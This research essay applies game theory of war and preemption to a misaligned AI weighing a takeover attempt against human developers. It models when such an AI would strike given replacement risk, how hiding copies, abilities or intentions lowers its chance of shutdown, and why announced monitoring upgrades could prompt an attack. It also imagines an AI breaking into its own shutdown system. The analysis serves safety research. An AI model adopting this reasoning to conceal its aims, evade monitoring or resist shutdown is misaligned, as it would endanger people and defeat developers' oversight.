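Powell's paper contains a close parallel. He considers a state whose ruling faction decides whether to go to war and expects to lose office if it settles. Take a war that the state has an even chance of winning and that destroys a tenth of what is at stake, so that it is worth 0.45 to the state. A settlement would give the state 0.5, so the state as a whole should settle. But suppose the faction gets 90% of the state's share while in office and 10% when out of it, and that its chance of staying in office is 20% after a settlement and 90% after a victory. For the faction,

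- settling is worth 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.13
- fighting is worth 0.45 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.37

The faction therefore takes its country into a war it would be better for the country to avoid. The faction's rivals would gain by promising it a generous share after it left office, but it cannot rely on them to keep that promise.

A misaligned AI facing replacement is like the faction, and later AIs are like the faction's rivals. AIs as a group might do best to wait while their power grows, but the current one might still attack early. Its position would be even worse than the faction's, because its successors do not exist yet and so cannot promise it anything.

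The strength of the motive depends on how much the successors' goals differ from the AI's. If the faction received half the state's share whether or not it held office, settling would be worth 0.25 to it and fighting 0.225, so it would settle. Similarly, an AI that expected later models to want what it wants would lose little by being replaced.

Salib (2023) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that improved AIs threaten their unimproved originals in the same way that they threaten people, so most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. The original could not count on correcting a mistake later because, as Salib notes, a successor with changed goals would want to keep them. But an AI can refuse to improve itself more easily than it can stop a company from building its replacement, so an AI that waits may lose ground to both people and other AIs. *Making deals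 with early schemers*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that this gives people an opportunity to make deals with misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over.

If fear of replacement forces an early takeover attempt, the first AI to try might be much weaker than the AIs in the usual takeover stories. It could be brilliant at some things and worse than an ordinary person at others, and people would have a better chance of defeating it.

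### Reasons it might wait anyway

An AI's goals may be more durable than this argument assumes. If it behaves perfectly in training to protect its goal, training has little to correct and may leave the goal unchanged. But training does not specifically preserve the goal either, and could alter it by accident while improving something else. A sufficiently skilled AI might learn to prevent this by steering its own training. If an AI can protect its goal before it can take over, it can wait, but otherwise it still has reason to hurry.

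The AI might also accept some change in its goal in return for greater ability. It might prefer a version of itself with slightly different aims and a much better chance of success to an exact copy with no chance. But a series of small changes, each acceptable to the AI at the time, can add up to a goal it would have rejected at the start.

An AI that people trust with important work has further reasons to wait. People might put it in charge of factories, weapons or computer security without it having to fight for control. If they also let it train later models, it might be able to give those models its own goals, and being replaced would then threaten those goals much less. This is conjecture, but it suggests that capable systems with little influence over their successors would face the most pressure to strike early.

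Takeover is also only one way for an AI to get what it wants. It could trade with people, seek legal protection or argue publicly for its aims, and its arguments might outlast it. These options may be better for an AI that has little time and poor odds in a fight. But people would have to allow them, and an AI that asked for something to further its own goals would reveal that those goals differed from theirs.

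### Choosing the moment to strike

In Saklakov's model, the AI should attack either immediately or never, because its odds of success and the risk of shutdown never change. An AI has a reason to delay an attack only if its prospects can improve.

Governments face a related choice when they hold a secret advantage that may not last. In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied when to risk exposing assets such as double agents and cracked codes. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) extended the model to a government that has found a flaw in a rival's computers. If the government waits, a more important occasion may come along, but the rival may repair the flaw first.

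In their main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and using the flaw halves its chance of surviving another year. If an unused flaw has a 10% chance of surviving the year, the government should use it at once, however low the stakes. If an unused flaw is sure to survive, the government should wait for stakes of at least 4. They suggest this helps explain the use of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws, so its makers were under pressure to use it before somebody fixed one of them.

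For an AI, the size of the prize may stay the same while the odds of winning it improve. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over, if it strikes after t years, is 1 − e^(−gt). This starts at zero and climbs towards certainty, faster when g is larger. Suppose also that people remove the AI at a rate h, whether by retraining it, retiring it or replacing it, so that its chance of still being there after t years is e^(−ht). Its chance of lasting until t and then succeeding is

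e^(−ht) × (1 − e^(−gt))

Waiting lowers the first part and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives (g + h)e^(−gt) = h, so the best time to strike is

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g/h)

and the chance of success at that moment is g/(g + h). The table shows the results, rounded, when g is 0.5 a year. A removal rate of 0.25 means a 22% chance of removal within a year, and a rate of 1 means a 63% chance.

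| Removal rate (h) | Best time to strike | Chance that the strike succeeds | AI takes over | AI attacks and fails | People remove it first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 2.2 years | 67% | 38% | 19% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.8 years | 33% | 15% | 30% | 56% |

Raising the removal rate from 0.25 to 1 cuts the chance of a takeover from about 38% to 15%, and the chance of any attack, successful or not, from 58% to 44%. It also makes the AI strike more than a year sooner and makes failed attacks more common. Failed attacks could still kill people, but a failed attack would have to do more than twice as much harm as a successful takeover before the higher removal rate increased the expected harm.

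These figures cover only one AI, but people usually replace a model they remove. Suppose every replacement also wants to take over, starts again from zero and faces the same g and h. If people carry on after each failed attack, a takeover comes after an average of 4.4 years at the lower removal rate and 3.8 years at the higher one. The higher rate is slightly worse because more AIs get a chance to attack. If people instead stop building such systems after the first attack, provided they survive it, the higher removal rate reduces the eventual chance of takeover from 67% to 33%. The benefit of forcing early attacks therefore depends heavily on whether the next model is safer and whether people respond to a failed attempt.

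An AI can also misjudge its prospects. If it faced a removal rate of 0.25 and thought g was 1 when it was really 0.5, it would strike after 1.6 years, expecting an 80% chance of success when the real chance was only 55%. With many AIs, the first attack will tend to come from one that has overestimated its prospects. If a hundred AIs independently estimated when they would be ready, and their estimates averaged ten years with a standard deviation of two, the earliest estimate would typically be about five years. Copies of one model would probably share the same error, though, so a hundred copies might behave more like one AI than like a hundred independent ones.

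The example exaggerates how readily an AI would attack, because it leaves out anything the AI might gain from peace or lose by failing. The AI in the earlier example valued coexistence at 60 and a takeover at 100, so it would not give up a secure peace for a one-in-three chance of takeover. But a high removal rate makes peace less secure, which increases the AI's incentive to attack.

The smooth rise in the chance of success is also a guess. An AI might have no chance until it could, say, run a power grid without human help. If that took two years, an earlier strike would be pointless, and a higher removal rate would mainly mean that fewer AIs lasted long enough to try. At a rate of 1, 14% would last two years, compared with 61% at a rate of 0.25. Alternatively, the chance of success might rise and then fall if people improved their monitoring and safety research faster than AIs improved.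 An AI that expected this would have to strike near the peak or give up on striking.

Finally, the AI may be able to lower h, which the example treats as set by people alone. People are more likely to remove an AI if they know what it can do and what it wants, and the AI may be able to hide both.

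## What changes when the AI can hide?

An AI that people don't suspect has less reason to expect a strike. The AI in the earlier examples values coexistence at 60, attacking at 30 and being struck first at 0. If people knew it was hostile, it might put q, the probability of being struck first if it waits, at 0.9. Waiting would then be worth only 6, so it would attack. If people had noticed nothing and it put q at 0.1, waiting would be worth 54, so it would wait. Hiding wouldn't protect it from routine replacement, though.

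Hiding also makes an attack more likely to succeed, because people who suspect nothing haven't prepared. Hiding therefore raises F, the value of striking first, while lowering q. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether the AI is hiding copies of itself, its abilities or its intentions.

### Hidden copies

Hidden submarines stabilize a nuclear balance because each side knows that the other has them. An AI's hidden copy would have the same effect only if people knew about it and believed it could do them serious harm. If a company deletes a model without knowing that a copy survives elsewhere, the copy has done nothing to deter the deletion but may still respond to it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the general problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine will destroy all life on earth after any American nuclear attack. The Americans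 learn about the machine only after a rogue general has launched an attack.

Suppose people suspect that the AI has copies they can't find. In the earlier example, they valued shutting the AI down first at 55. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that a surviving copy will attack them and win, that value falls to 44, and their critical risk rises from about 8% to 27%. They become slower to strike, which is a kind of stability, but it means leaving a possibly hostile AI running because they are afraid to stop it. They might also plan a much broader strike, such as disconnecting whole data centres, which would hit harmless AIs too.

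Copies also change the AI's calculation. Suppose a copy would keep operating in a small way after a shutdown, so that being struck first is worth 20 to the AI instead of 0. Its critical risk rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so it is more patient. But if the copy would also survive a failed attack, failure is worth 20 too. Attacking is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, and the critical risk is (60 − 44) / (60 − 20) = 0.4, lower than the 0.5 without copies. So a copy makes this AI more patient only if attacking would endanger the copy. That could happen if people would search the world for copies after an attack but not after an ordinary shutdown.

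Hidden copies of an AI would be difficult to deter, because a threat of punishment has little force against something that doesn't expect to be found. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) was written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. It calls a rogue AI a blind spot in security doctrine, which concentrates on human adversaries, and warns that such an AI might be impossible to deter, partly because its motives would differ from ours.

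### Hidden abilities

A hidden ability can't deter people, and it leads them to overrate their chances in a war. Suppose people think they would win with probability 0.95, while an AI with a secret means of attack puts its own chance at 0.3. In the bargaining model, if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, people will accept no less than 0.855 of the prize and the AI no less than 0.27. These shares add up to 1.125, so no division satisfies both. If the AI could persuade people that its estimate was right, they would accept as little as 0.63, and a deal would be possible again.

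Fearon asked why states don't avoid war by telling each other what they know, and the same question applies to an AI that can hide. Two fully rational sides with the same information should agree on the odds of winning, and both would avoid the damage of a war by sharing their information. Ignorance alone therefore can't explain a war between them. Fearon argues that they keep information private because each side has reasons to mislead the other. It may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or understate it to preserve a surprise, as Japan did before attacking Russia in 1904.

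A misaligned AI that people can still switch off seems to have much stronger reasons to understate its strength than to exaggerate it. Admitting that it might defeat them would invite an immediate shutdown. It could also lose some abilities by revealing them, because the owner of a flawed computer system can repair it after learning of the flaw. Lindsay and Gartzke's *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* contrasts cyber weapons, which usually have to stay secret to work, with nuclear weapons, which their owners can mostly advertise.

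Green and Long describe the choices of a state with a fragile secret of this kind. If it says nothing, the secret deters nobody. If it claims the capability without proof, its rival probably won't believe it, and if it demonstrates the capability, its rival can look for a countermeasure. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival could counter it. By that standard, an AI might advertise its strength once it was out of human reach, but would be unlikely to do so earlier.

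An AI that can hide could know a good deal about human plans while people knew little about its own. Models learn from public text, which includes AI companies' safety policies, researchers' methods for testing models, and laws on who may intervene. The AI wouldn't know everything, since people can keep secrets too, and it might misjudge its own abilities.

Goldstein thinks the odds of winning would be hard to judge for reasons besides poor tests and the lack of earlier wars. The two sides might fight over information or large parts of the internet instead of territory. Germs and poisons that kill people may do nothing to software. People have little insight into how an AI arrives at its strategies, and it might make decisions in nanoseconds, with unknown effects on who would win.

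Goldstein acknowledges that the two sides could be equally unsure, but he thinks they would probably also disagree. AIs might analyse the same data differently from people. People who regard AI as a docile tool might think they are certain to win and see no reason to bargain. Either side might bluff, and a bluff is more persuasive when nobody has a good baseline to compare it with. Overconfidence seems the most worrying of these problems, since it could cause harm even if the AI were trying to be honest.

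Better negotiators might not solve the problem. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, prove that when only one side knows its own strength, sometimes no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that an AI is strong and an 80% chance that it is weak. A strong AI would have a 50% chance of winning a war, and a weak one 10%. If there is a war, each side loses the equivalent of 5% of the prize.

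A strong AI expects 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from fighting, so it will accept no less. If peace were certain, a weak AI could claim to be strong and get the same share, so people would have to give 0.45 to either kind and keep 0.55. They would refuse that deal because they expect 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.77 from fighting. A strong AI can get a larger share than a weak one only if claiming to be strong carries a risk of war that a weak AI wouldn't take. In this example the chance of war is at least about 15%, whatever the rules of the negotiation.

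More generally, some risk of war is unavoidable when

φ < (1 − h)(p_strong − p_weak)

where φ is the combined cost of war to the two sides, h is the probability that the AI is strong, and the p's are the chances of victory for a strong and a weak AI. In the example, 0.1 is less than 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the gap between strong and weak were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the right-hand side would be 0.08 and a peaceful bargain would exist.

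The proof assumes that the AI can't verify its strength, which is realistic for abilities that stop working once revealed. Its other assumptions favor peace, since both sides can sign a binding treaty and neither gains by striking first. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* leaves out this difficulty by assuming that there is no private information and that all commitments are credible. DiGiovanni doubts that relaxing these assumptions would change which measures against conflict look most promising. But the model covers bargaining between two advanced AIs, and they might be able to make and verify promises in ways that people can't.

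Baliga and Sjöström find that peace is much easier to reach when both sides know the odds of victory and the only secret is how much each minds fighting. A mediator can propose dividing the prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning. Both will accept, because war would bring them the same share on average, minus the losses from fighting. This suggests that people negotiating with an AI might need to know what it can do more than how willing it is to fight. The result may fail when striking first gives an advantage and nobody can enforce the deal.

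### Hidden intentions

A hostile AI that behaves well looks like a harmless one. People with a critical risk of 8% would leave all well-behaved AIs running if they thought 5% of them were hostile, and would shut them all down if they thought 10% were. A hostile AI couldn't accept a deal without revealing that it was hostile, and people might not know there was anything to settle. Both governments in a nuclear crisis know they are in one, but an AI could be considering an attack while its developers think nothing is wrong.

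Asking the AI about its intentions wouldn't help much. If people treat AIs better for giving one answer than another, every AI has a reason to give that answer, whatever its goals.

Schelling found that calculating players' fears don't amplify each other, but he assumed that each player knew how likely the other was to attack unprovoked. Baliga and Sjöström drop that assumption and get a very different result, which they call the Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes. Two equally strong players each decide whether to attack, and attacking lowers a player's payoff by an amount the other can't observe. Suppose that striking first raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, war lowers each player's payoff by 0.2, and the hidden losses from attacking are spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.29.

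Peace is worth 0.5 to each player, and a surprise attack is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 minus the player's private cost. About 10% of possible players have a private cost below 0.1, so they will attack even a rival they trust. The rest prefer peace, but would attack if they were sure the rival was about to. A 10% risk of attack is enough to make those with costs just above 0.1 strike first, which raises the share of attackers to 19%. That risk makes the next group strike, which raises the share to 27%, and so on until every player attacks. War is then certain, even though about 90% of players would have kept the peace with a rival they trusted.

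None of these players is nervous or irrational. The trap requires that the private costs vary enough and that no possible player is too reluctant ever to attack. If the costs ran from 0.08 to 0.5, nearly half of the possible players would never attack, and the reasoning would stop with about 9% attacking. An AI with a strong enough inhibition against harming people would be such a player. Good evidence that many AIs had this inhibition could therefore calm people's fears, even if nobody could tell which ones had it.

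The model assumes that the two players are evenly matched and fully aware of the danger, but both assumptions might fail for people and an AI. If the AI hid its intentions perfectly, people wouldn't be afraid, so the AI wouldn't have their fear to react to. The trap is a greater danger when people half suspect the AI and the AI can tell.

Talking can sometimes keep players from arming or attacking out of fear. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) considers a small chance that a player wants new weapons whatever its rival does. Under some conditions, this chance makes an arms race certain. But if such players are rare enough, exchanging messages before deciding can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. Baliga and Sjöström explain how this works when the choice is whether to attack. Moderately wary players send a tough message because it lets them match what the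 rival then does. The most aggressive players send a friendly message and attack anyway. Since the wary players have identified themselves, few of those sending friendly messages will attack out of fear, so the most peaceful players can risk trusting them.

This seems unlikely to work for an AI that people can switch off. If a wary AI sent a tough message, people would probably switch it off before it could match anything. It would do better to send a friendly message, which would make everyone's friendly messages less informative.

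Even very small differences in what each side knows can matter. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, two players decide in each period whether to attack, and any attack ends the peace for good. If both know exactly what peace is worth, it can last as long as each prefers it to a surprise attack, so that C is greater than F. But if each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace, it can't be sure that the other's estimate is high enough to keep it from attacking. Peace then lasts only if

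(C₁ − F₁)(C₂ − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂)

where W is the value of attacking at the same time as the other side. The left-hand side measures what the two would lose by attacking a peaceful rival, and the right-hand side measures what they would gain by not being caught waiting. Surprisingly, the condition stays the same however accurate the estimates become, as long as they aren't perfect.

In the running example, the AI has C − F = 30. Suppose that attacking people who are already moving against it is worth 10 to the AI, so its W − S = 10. People have C − F = 5, and suppose that striking at the same moment as the AI is worth 50 to them, so their W − S = 50. The left-hand side is then 30 × 5 = 150 and the right-hand side is 10 × 50 = 500, so peace breaks down even though both sides prefer it to attacking. This happens mainly because people lose so little by shutting the AI down. If they lost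 more by giving up its services, so that their F fell to 40 and their W to 36, the left-hand side would be 600, the right-hand side would be 360, and peace would hold.

In the model, the two sides are uncertain about the value of peace, not about who would win, though Chassang and Padro i Miquel note that uncertainty about F would have much the same effect. They also find that unequal strength can favour peace, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side gains little by launching one. This works only if the weaker side can still make attacking it unattractive, which a weak AI usually couldn't do. The inequality must also be obvious to both sides, which it wouldn't be if the AI were hiding its abilities.

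### Two effects of better detection

Better detection makes an attack by an AI more likely to fail, but it also makes waiting riskier for the AI if it has something to hide.

Suppose a hostile AI faces one check a year for five years, and people shut it down if it fails any of them. If it passes all five, it gets lasting coexistence, which it values at 60. It could instead attack before the first check, and the attack would have a 30% chance of success if nobody noticed in time. Monitoring is as likely to catch an attack as each check is to expose a waiting AI.

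| Chance of detection each time | q over five checks | Value of attacking (F) | Critical risk | AI's better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 0.50 | Wait |
| 10% | 0.41 | 27 | 0.55 | Wait |
| 20% | 0.67 | 24 | 0.60 | Attack |
| 50% | 0.97 | 15 | 0.75 | Attack |
| 90% | 1.00 | 3 | 0.95 | Attack |

Better detection raises the critical risk, because attacks fail more often. But it raises q faster, because a waiting AI has to pass every check, while an attacker has to escape notice only once. If detection improves from 10% to 20%, an AI that would have waited attacks instead, with a 24% chance of success. Detection has to reach 90% to bring that chance down to 3%.

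The table makes poor detection look safer than it is, because it assumes that an AI that passes all five checks never attacks afterwards. An AI that was using those years to become stronger might attack later with better odds. The result also depends on detection being as good at exposing a quiet AI as it is at stopping an attack. If people could stop 90% of attacks but had only a 20% chance of exposing a quiet AI at each check, the critical risk would be 0.95 and q only 0.67, so the AI would wait. Monitoring that stops attacks in progress therefore does more for stability than tests that expose hostile aims, but it leaves more hostile AIs in place.

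The most dangerous period may come just before an expected improvement in monitoring. Suppose developers announce that, after this year's check, the chance of detection will rise from 10% to 50%. The AI has about a 6% chance of passing one easy check and four hard ones, so waiting is worth about 3, while attacking now, under the old monitoring, is worth 27. If the better monitoring had arrived without warning, the AI would still have attacked, but with a 15% chance of success instead of 27%. This is the preventive motive again, with the AI as the side that expects to grow weaker. This result comes from the model, and nobody has observed it in a real system.

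Developers could respond by introducing improvements without announcing them. But secrecy would make it harder for other companies to adopt a good method and for outsiders to check whether it works. An AI might also use published research to guess what was coming.

Inspections can create a different problem, even when they are always accurate. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), a small power decides whether to try to acquire advanced weapons, and a big power then decides whether to attack it. Some big powers would always attack and some never would, but an opportunistic one attacks if it learns that the small power is unarmed. The big power can't promise not to use what the inspectors find. Without inspections, doubt about whether the small power is armed gives it some protection even if it has no weapons. Inspections remove that doubt, which gives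 the small power a strong reason to arm.

An AI might similarly try to gain power if it expected tests to show that people could safely delete it. However, the doubt that protects the small power would often endanger an AI, because people who suspected that it had dangerous hidden abilities would be more likely to shut it down, at least while they thought they still could. The model includes a similar possibility, in which the small power has a small chance of being a type that might share its weapons with terrorists, and the big power attacks if it takes the discovery of weapons as a sign of that type.

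These results complicate the case for detection but don't overturn it. Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, war games involving AI, and more research on interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal states. He also suggests designing AIs to analyse information as people do, so that the two sides are more likely to agree on the odds. Capability tests directly address the problem in Baliga and Sjöström's proof by narrowing the gap between the strongest and the weakest AI that people might be facing. If the gap is small enough, a peaceful bargain exists.

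Interpretability could raise or lower q, depending on what people would do without it. Suppose the human critical risk is 8%, and a test flags 80% of hostile AIs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If people think 5% of AIs are hostile, they would trust all of them without the test, so the test raises a hostile AI's chance of being shut down from zero to 80%. If they think 10% are hostile, they would shut all of them down without the test. With the test, only about 2% of the AIs it clears are hostile, so people can leave those running. The chance of shutdown then falls from 100% to 5% for a harmless AI and to 80% for a hostile one.

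An AI with a 1% chance of winning may also attack if it expects people to find it, but it will nearly always fail, and it may be too weak to do much harm. People can therefore risk alarming weak AIs but not strong ones, which is a good reason to develop detection early, before systems are dangerous. But they would need to know that the AI really was weak, and an AI hiding its abilities would look weak too.

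## What happened when states hid their weapons?

The behaviour of rival states is the closest thing to a real test of these models. Such states have attacked each other out of fear, bombed suspected weapons programmes and built weapons that work only while they stay secret.

### How often fear starts a war

Preemptive wars have been rare, which suggests that mutual fear does not easily lead rivals to fight. The political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in the past century, according to a Carnegie Council article: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the Six-Day War of 1967, which began when Israel attacked Egypt. Reiter counted a war as preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon.

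Even a count of three preemptive wars may be too high. In Fearon's account of 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's future strength, which is a preventive motive. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus 2007) challenges the usual description of the 1967 war as preemptive.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted both kinds together and got a much higher figure: between 19% and 33% of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, with a best estimate of 29%. He used databases that record who attacked first and who wanted to overturn the status quo. If a state that was content with the status quo attacked one that wasn't, he assumed that it feared an attack or a loss of power. Fifteen wars fit this description, 53 didn't, and 11 were unclear.

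The rule is crude, and Lindley acknowledges that it classifies the American war in Vietnam as preemptive or preventive, which many analysts would dispute. It also can't separate preemptive from preventive motives, because the databases don't show how soon the attacker expected trouble. But if both counts are roughly right, most wars that states started out of fear were preventive. By analogy, an AI's expectation that people will replace it next year may be more dangerous than a sudden fear that they will shut it down today.

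Fearful attackers often had poor odds. In Lindley's 15 clear cases, the attacker had on average about 45% of the two sides' combined power, measured by factors such as population, steel production and military spending. States that attacked to change the status quo had about 70%. By one database's coding, the fearful attackers won 47% of their wars and the others won 66%. So states do sometimes attack when they are weaker, as the AI in the earlier example would if it thought a human strike was likely enough.

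Reiter's count leaves out the crises in which leaders feared an attack but held back, so it doesn't show how often leaders with that fear struck first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, had good intelligence that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. She turned down a preemptive air strike, largely because she wanted to be sure of American support afterwards. An AI attempting a takeover may have no ally whose support it could lose by striking first.

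Leaders may also have moral reasons for holding back. The United States had a strong motive to attack preventively in the late 1940s, when it had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union didn't. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper the Pentagon released, suggests that the main reason it didn't attack was probably a strong aversion to starting wars. An AI might have a similar inhibition, but only if its training happened to produce one.

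The rarity of preemptive war may also partly reflect the precautions that states have taken, such as putting missiles on submarines.

### Two attacks on Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq had started it up. Israel's leaders believed Iraq would use it to make material for nuclear bombs. The attack closed off that route, but Iraq then put far more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Foreign inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about how far the attack caused Iraq to expand it. If people deleted one conspicuous AI, other AIs might learn to be less conspicuous, and so might companies that wanted to keep building them.

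In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, arguing that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons and reviving its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors had been back in the country for months without finding an active programme, and the invaders didn't find one either.

In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro explain how a government could make this mistake without being irrational. In the standard model of preventive war, shifts in power simply happen. They point out that a state usually has to decide to arm, and that its rival may respond to that decision. If the rival can see the weapons programme begin, it can threaten war before the weapons are ready, so the state has no reason to start. But if the state can hide the programme, it may hope to finish the weapons before its rival finds out. The rival knows this, so it may attack even when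 it has found no evidence of a programme.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival has a secret programme. It would lose 20 by attacking and 100 by letting the rival finish, so it attacks if it puts the chance of a programme above 20%. If its spies would detect a programme half the time but find nothing, the chance falls only to 25%, and the government still attacks. Three out of four such attacks would hit a country with no programme. If the spies would detect a programme 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 12%, and the government does not attack.

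Now suppose that the government loses only 10 by attacking. It then attacks whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that the target is arming, even with the better spies, and 88% of these attacks would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the target's decision about whether to arm. But Debs and Monteiro include that decision and reach a similar conclusion, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that isn't arming.

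People lose far less by shutting down an AI than by invading a country, so people with a critical risk of 8% would shut down many harmless systems, and they would mostly be right to. The harm comes from what other AIs might learn from these shutdowns. Even an AI with no plans to attack would have reason to expect a strike, because finding no evidence against it wouldn't prove it harmless.

Saddam Hussein could have done more to prove that he had no banned weapons. After his capture he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his refusal to readmit inspectors. Proof would have reassured the United States but, as he saw it, invited Iran to attack. An AI could face a similar problem if it had both suspicious developers and rival AIs.

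### Weapons that can't be advertised

A state that develops a weapon in secret may eventually be able to reveal it. That may never be possible with a cyber weapon aimed at nuclear command, the computers and communications through which leaders order a launch, because revealing it would let the target repair the weakness it exploits. Lindsay and Gartzke conclude that such weapons are more useful for attacks than for threats, unlike nuclear weapons, which are more useful for threats.

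A hidden capability is especially dangerous in a confrontation between nuclear powers. Suppose one side has secretly found a way to block the other's missiles. It will be bolder because it thinks it can escape retaliation, while the other side will stand firm because it thinks its missiles work. Each is acting sensibly on what it knows, so neither backs down. The first side is also under pressure to act before a software update removes its advantage.

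The United States had a secret Cold War programme to disrupt Soviet nuclear command electronically. As Lawfare's *Digital Strangelove* recounts, it might have limited the damage in a nuclear war, but the Americans couldn't use it to deter the Soviets without revealing it. The Soviets found out anyway through a spy in NATO and changed their communications protocols.

The Americans were much more open about some other capabilities. In 1986 the US Navy published a strategy that discussed hunting Soviet missile submarines in a war. The contrast fits Green and Long's point about countermeasures, since the Soviets could change a protocol far more quickly than replace a fleet of submarines. Green and Long stress that a long peacetime rivalry also gives states political reasons to reveal capabilities.

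States can also reveal part of what they have. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how governments choose what to show and when, with cases including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. But disclosure has other drawbacks, such as the risk that the technology will spread, which Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Correspondence*.

An AI's most useful secrets, such as a flaw in the system people use to shut it down, would probably resemble the electronic programme more than the submarine hunters. The AI would also lack the security that lets rival states hint at and demonstrate their capabilities over a long period, because it might not survive that long.

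### War games with a secret weapon

Records of real cyber attacks on nuclear command are scarce and mostly classified, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used war games to study how people might behave. Between 2018 and 2020 they recruited 580 players, both online and in the United States, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Of these players, 71% were American and 56% had at least fifteen years of professional experience. They included military officers, officials, academics, students and at least one former head of state.

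The players formed 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power called Our State. In the first round, an equally strong neighbour, Other State, stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared that it now ruled the region. In the second round, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Each team discussed the crisis and wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen actions that ranged from diplomacy to nuclear attack.

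The organisers varied two things at random. Some teams had a secret cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. Some teams learned from their intelligence service that Other State had the same weapon against them. The four groups of teams therefore had the weapon, faced it, did both or did neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, round 1 | Planned a cyber attack on nuclear command, round 2 | Planned a nuclear attack, round 2 |
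| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Just over 30% (both groups combined) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30% (both groups combined) | 0% |

No team chose a nuclear attack in the first round, and only 9% did in the second, all of which had the secret weapon. Fear of the enemy's weapon seems to have made players more restrained, the opposite of what many strategists expected. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60% in the first round and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. No team's written plan gave fear of a cyber attack as a reason for using them.

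The teams that had the cyber weapon trusted it more than they had reason to. The organisers described the weapon and the weakness in nearly identical terms, including the same doubts, yet players tended to overrate the weapon and play down the weakness. Just over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon even included one in their second-round plans. The weapon also encouraged other attacks. Of the 43 teams whose written plans described trying to disable Other State's nuclear forces, 19 combined the cyber weapon with other means, such as air strikes or special forces. Only four planned to use other means alone.

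To make sure they could still retaliate, some vulnerable teams also took the dangerous step of giving junior commanders permission to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to let machines do it. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyber attack on its command system. In a 2022 Hoover Institution article, Schneider wrote that vulnerable teams "often" delegated authority this way. Schneider and colleagues give examples but no count, so it isn't clear how common this was.

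The figures for nuclear attacks come from very few teams. About 95 teams played the second round, according to the list of sessions in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, so only eight or nine chose a nuclear attack. The gap between 21% and 11% could easily be chance. The link with the secret weapon is less likely to be chance. If the weapon made no difference, the probability of all eight attacks coming from the half of the teams that had it would be well under 1%.

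Ellsberg's formula helps explain the restraint. An enemy's secret weapon lowers the critical risk by making it worse to be struck first, since retaliation may fail. But it also raises the critical risk by making a state doubt that its own first strike would work. The second effect seems to have mattered more to these players. One said the team "didn't think we'd be able to" use its nuclear weapons because of the enemy's cyber weapon.

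An AI that had secretly broken into its own shutdown system would resemble the teams with the weapon. If it shared the players' overconfidence, it would overestimate F, its payoff from striking first, and attack too readily. People who suspected the break-in would resemble the vulnerable teams, and might respond by setting up shutdowns that needed no human decision. Those would be harder for the AI to block, but a false alarm could trigger them.

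The comparison is limited. In the games, each team made one plan per round, and no opponent responded to it. The two states were equal in everything except cyber weapons, whereas people and an AI would differ in other ways too. Schneider and colleagues also made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one is likely to be, so that if even this weapon had no effect, they could be confident in that result. Earlier case studies and experiments had found little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent.

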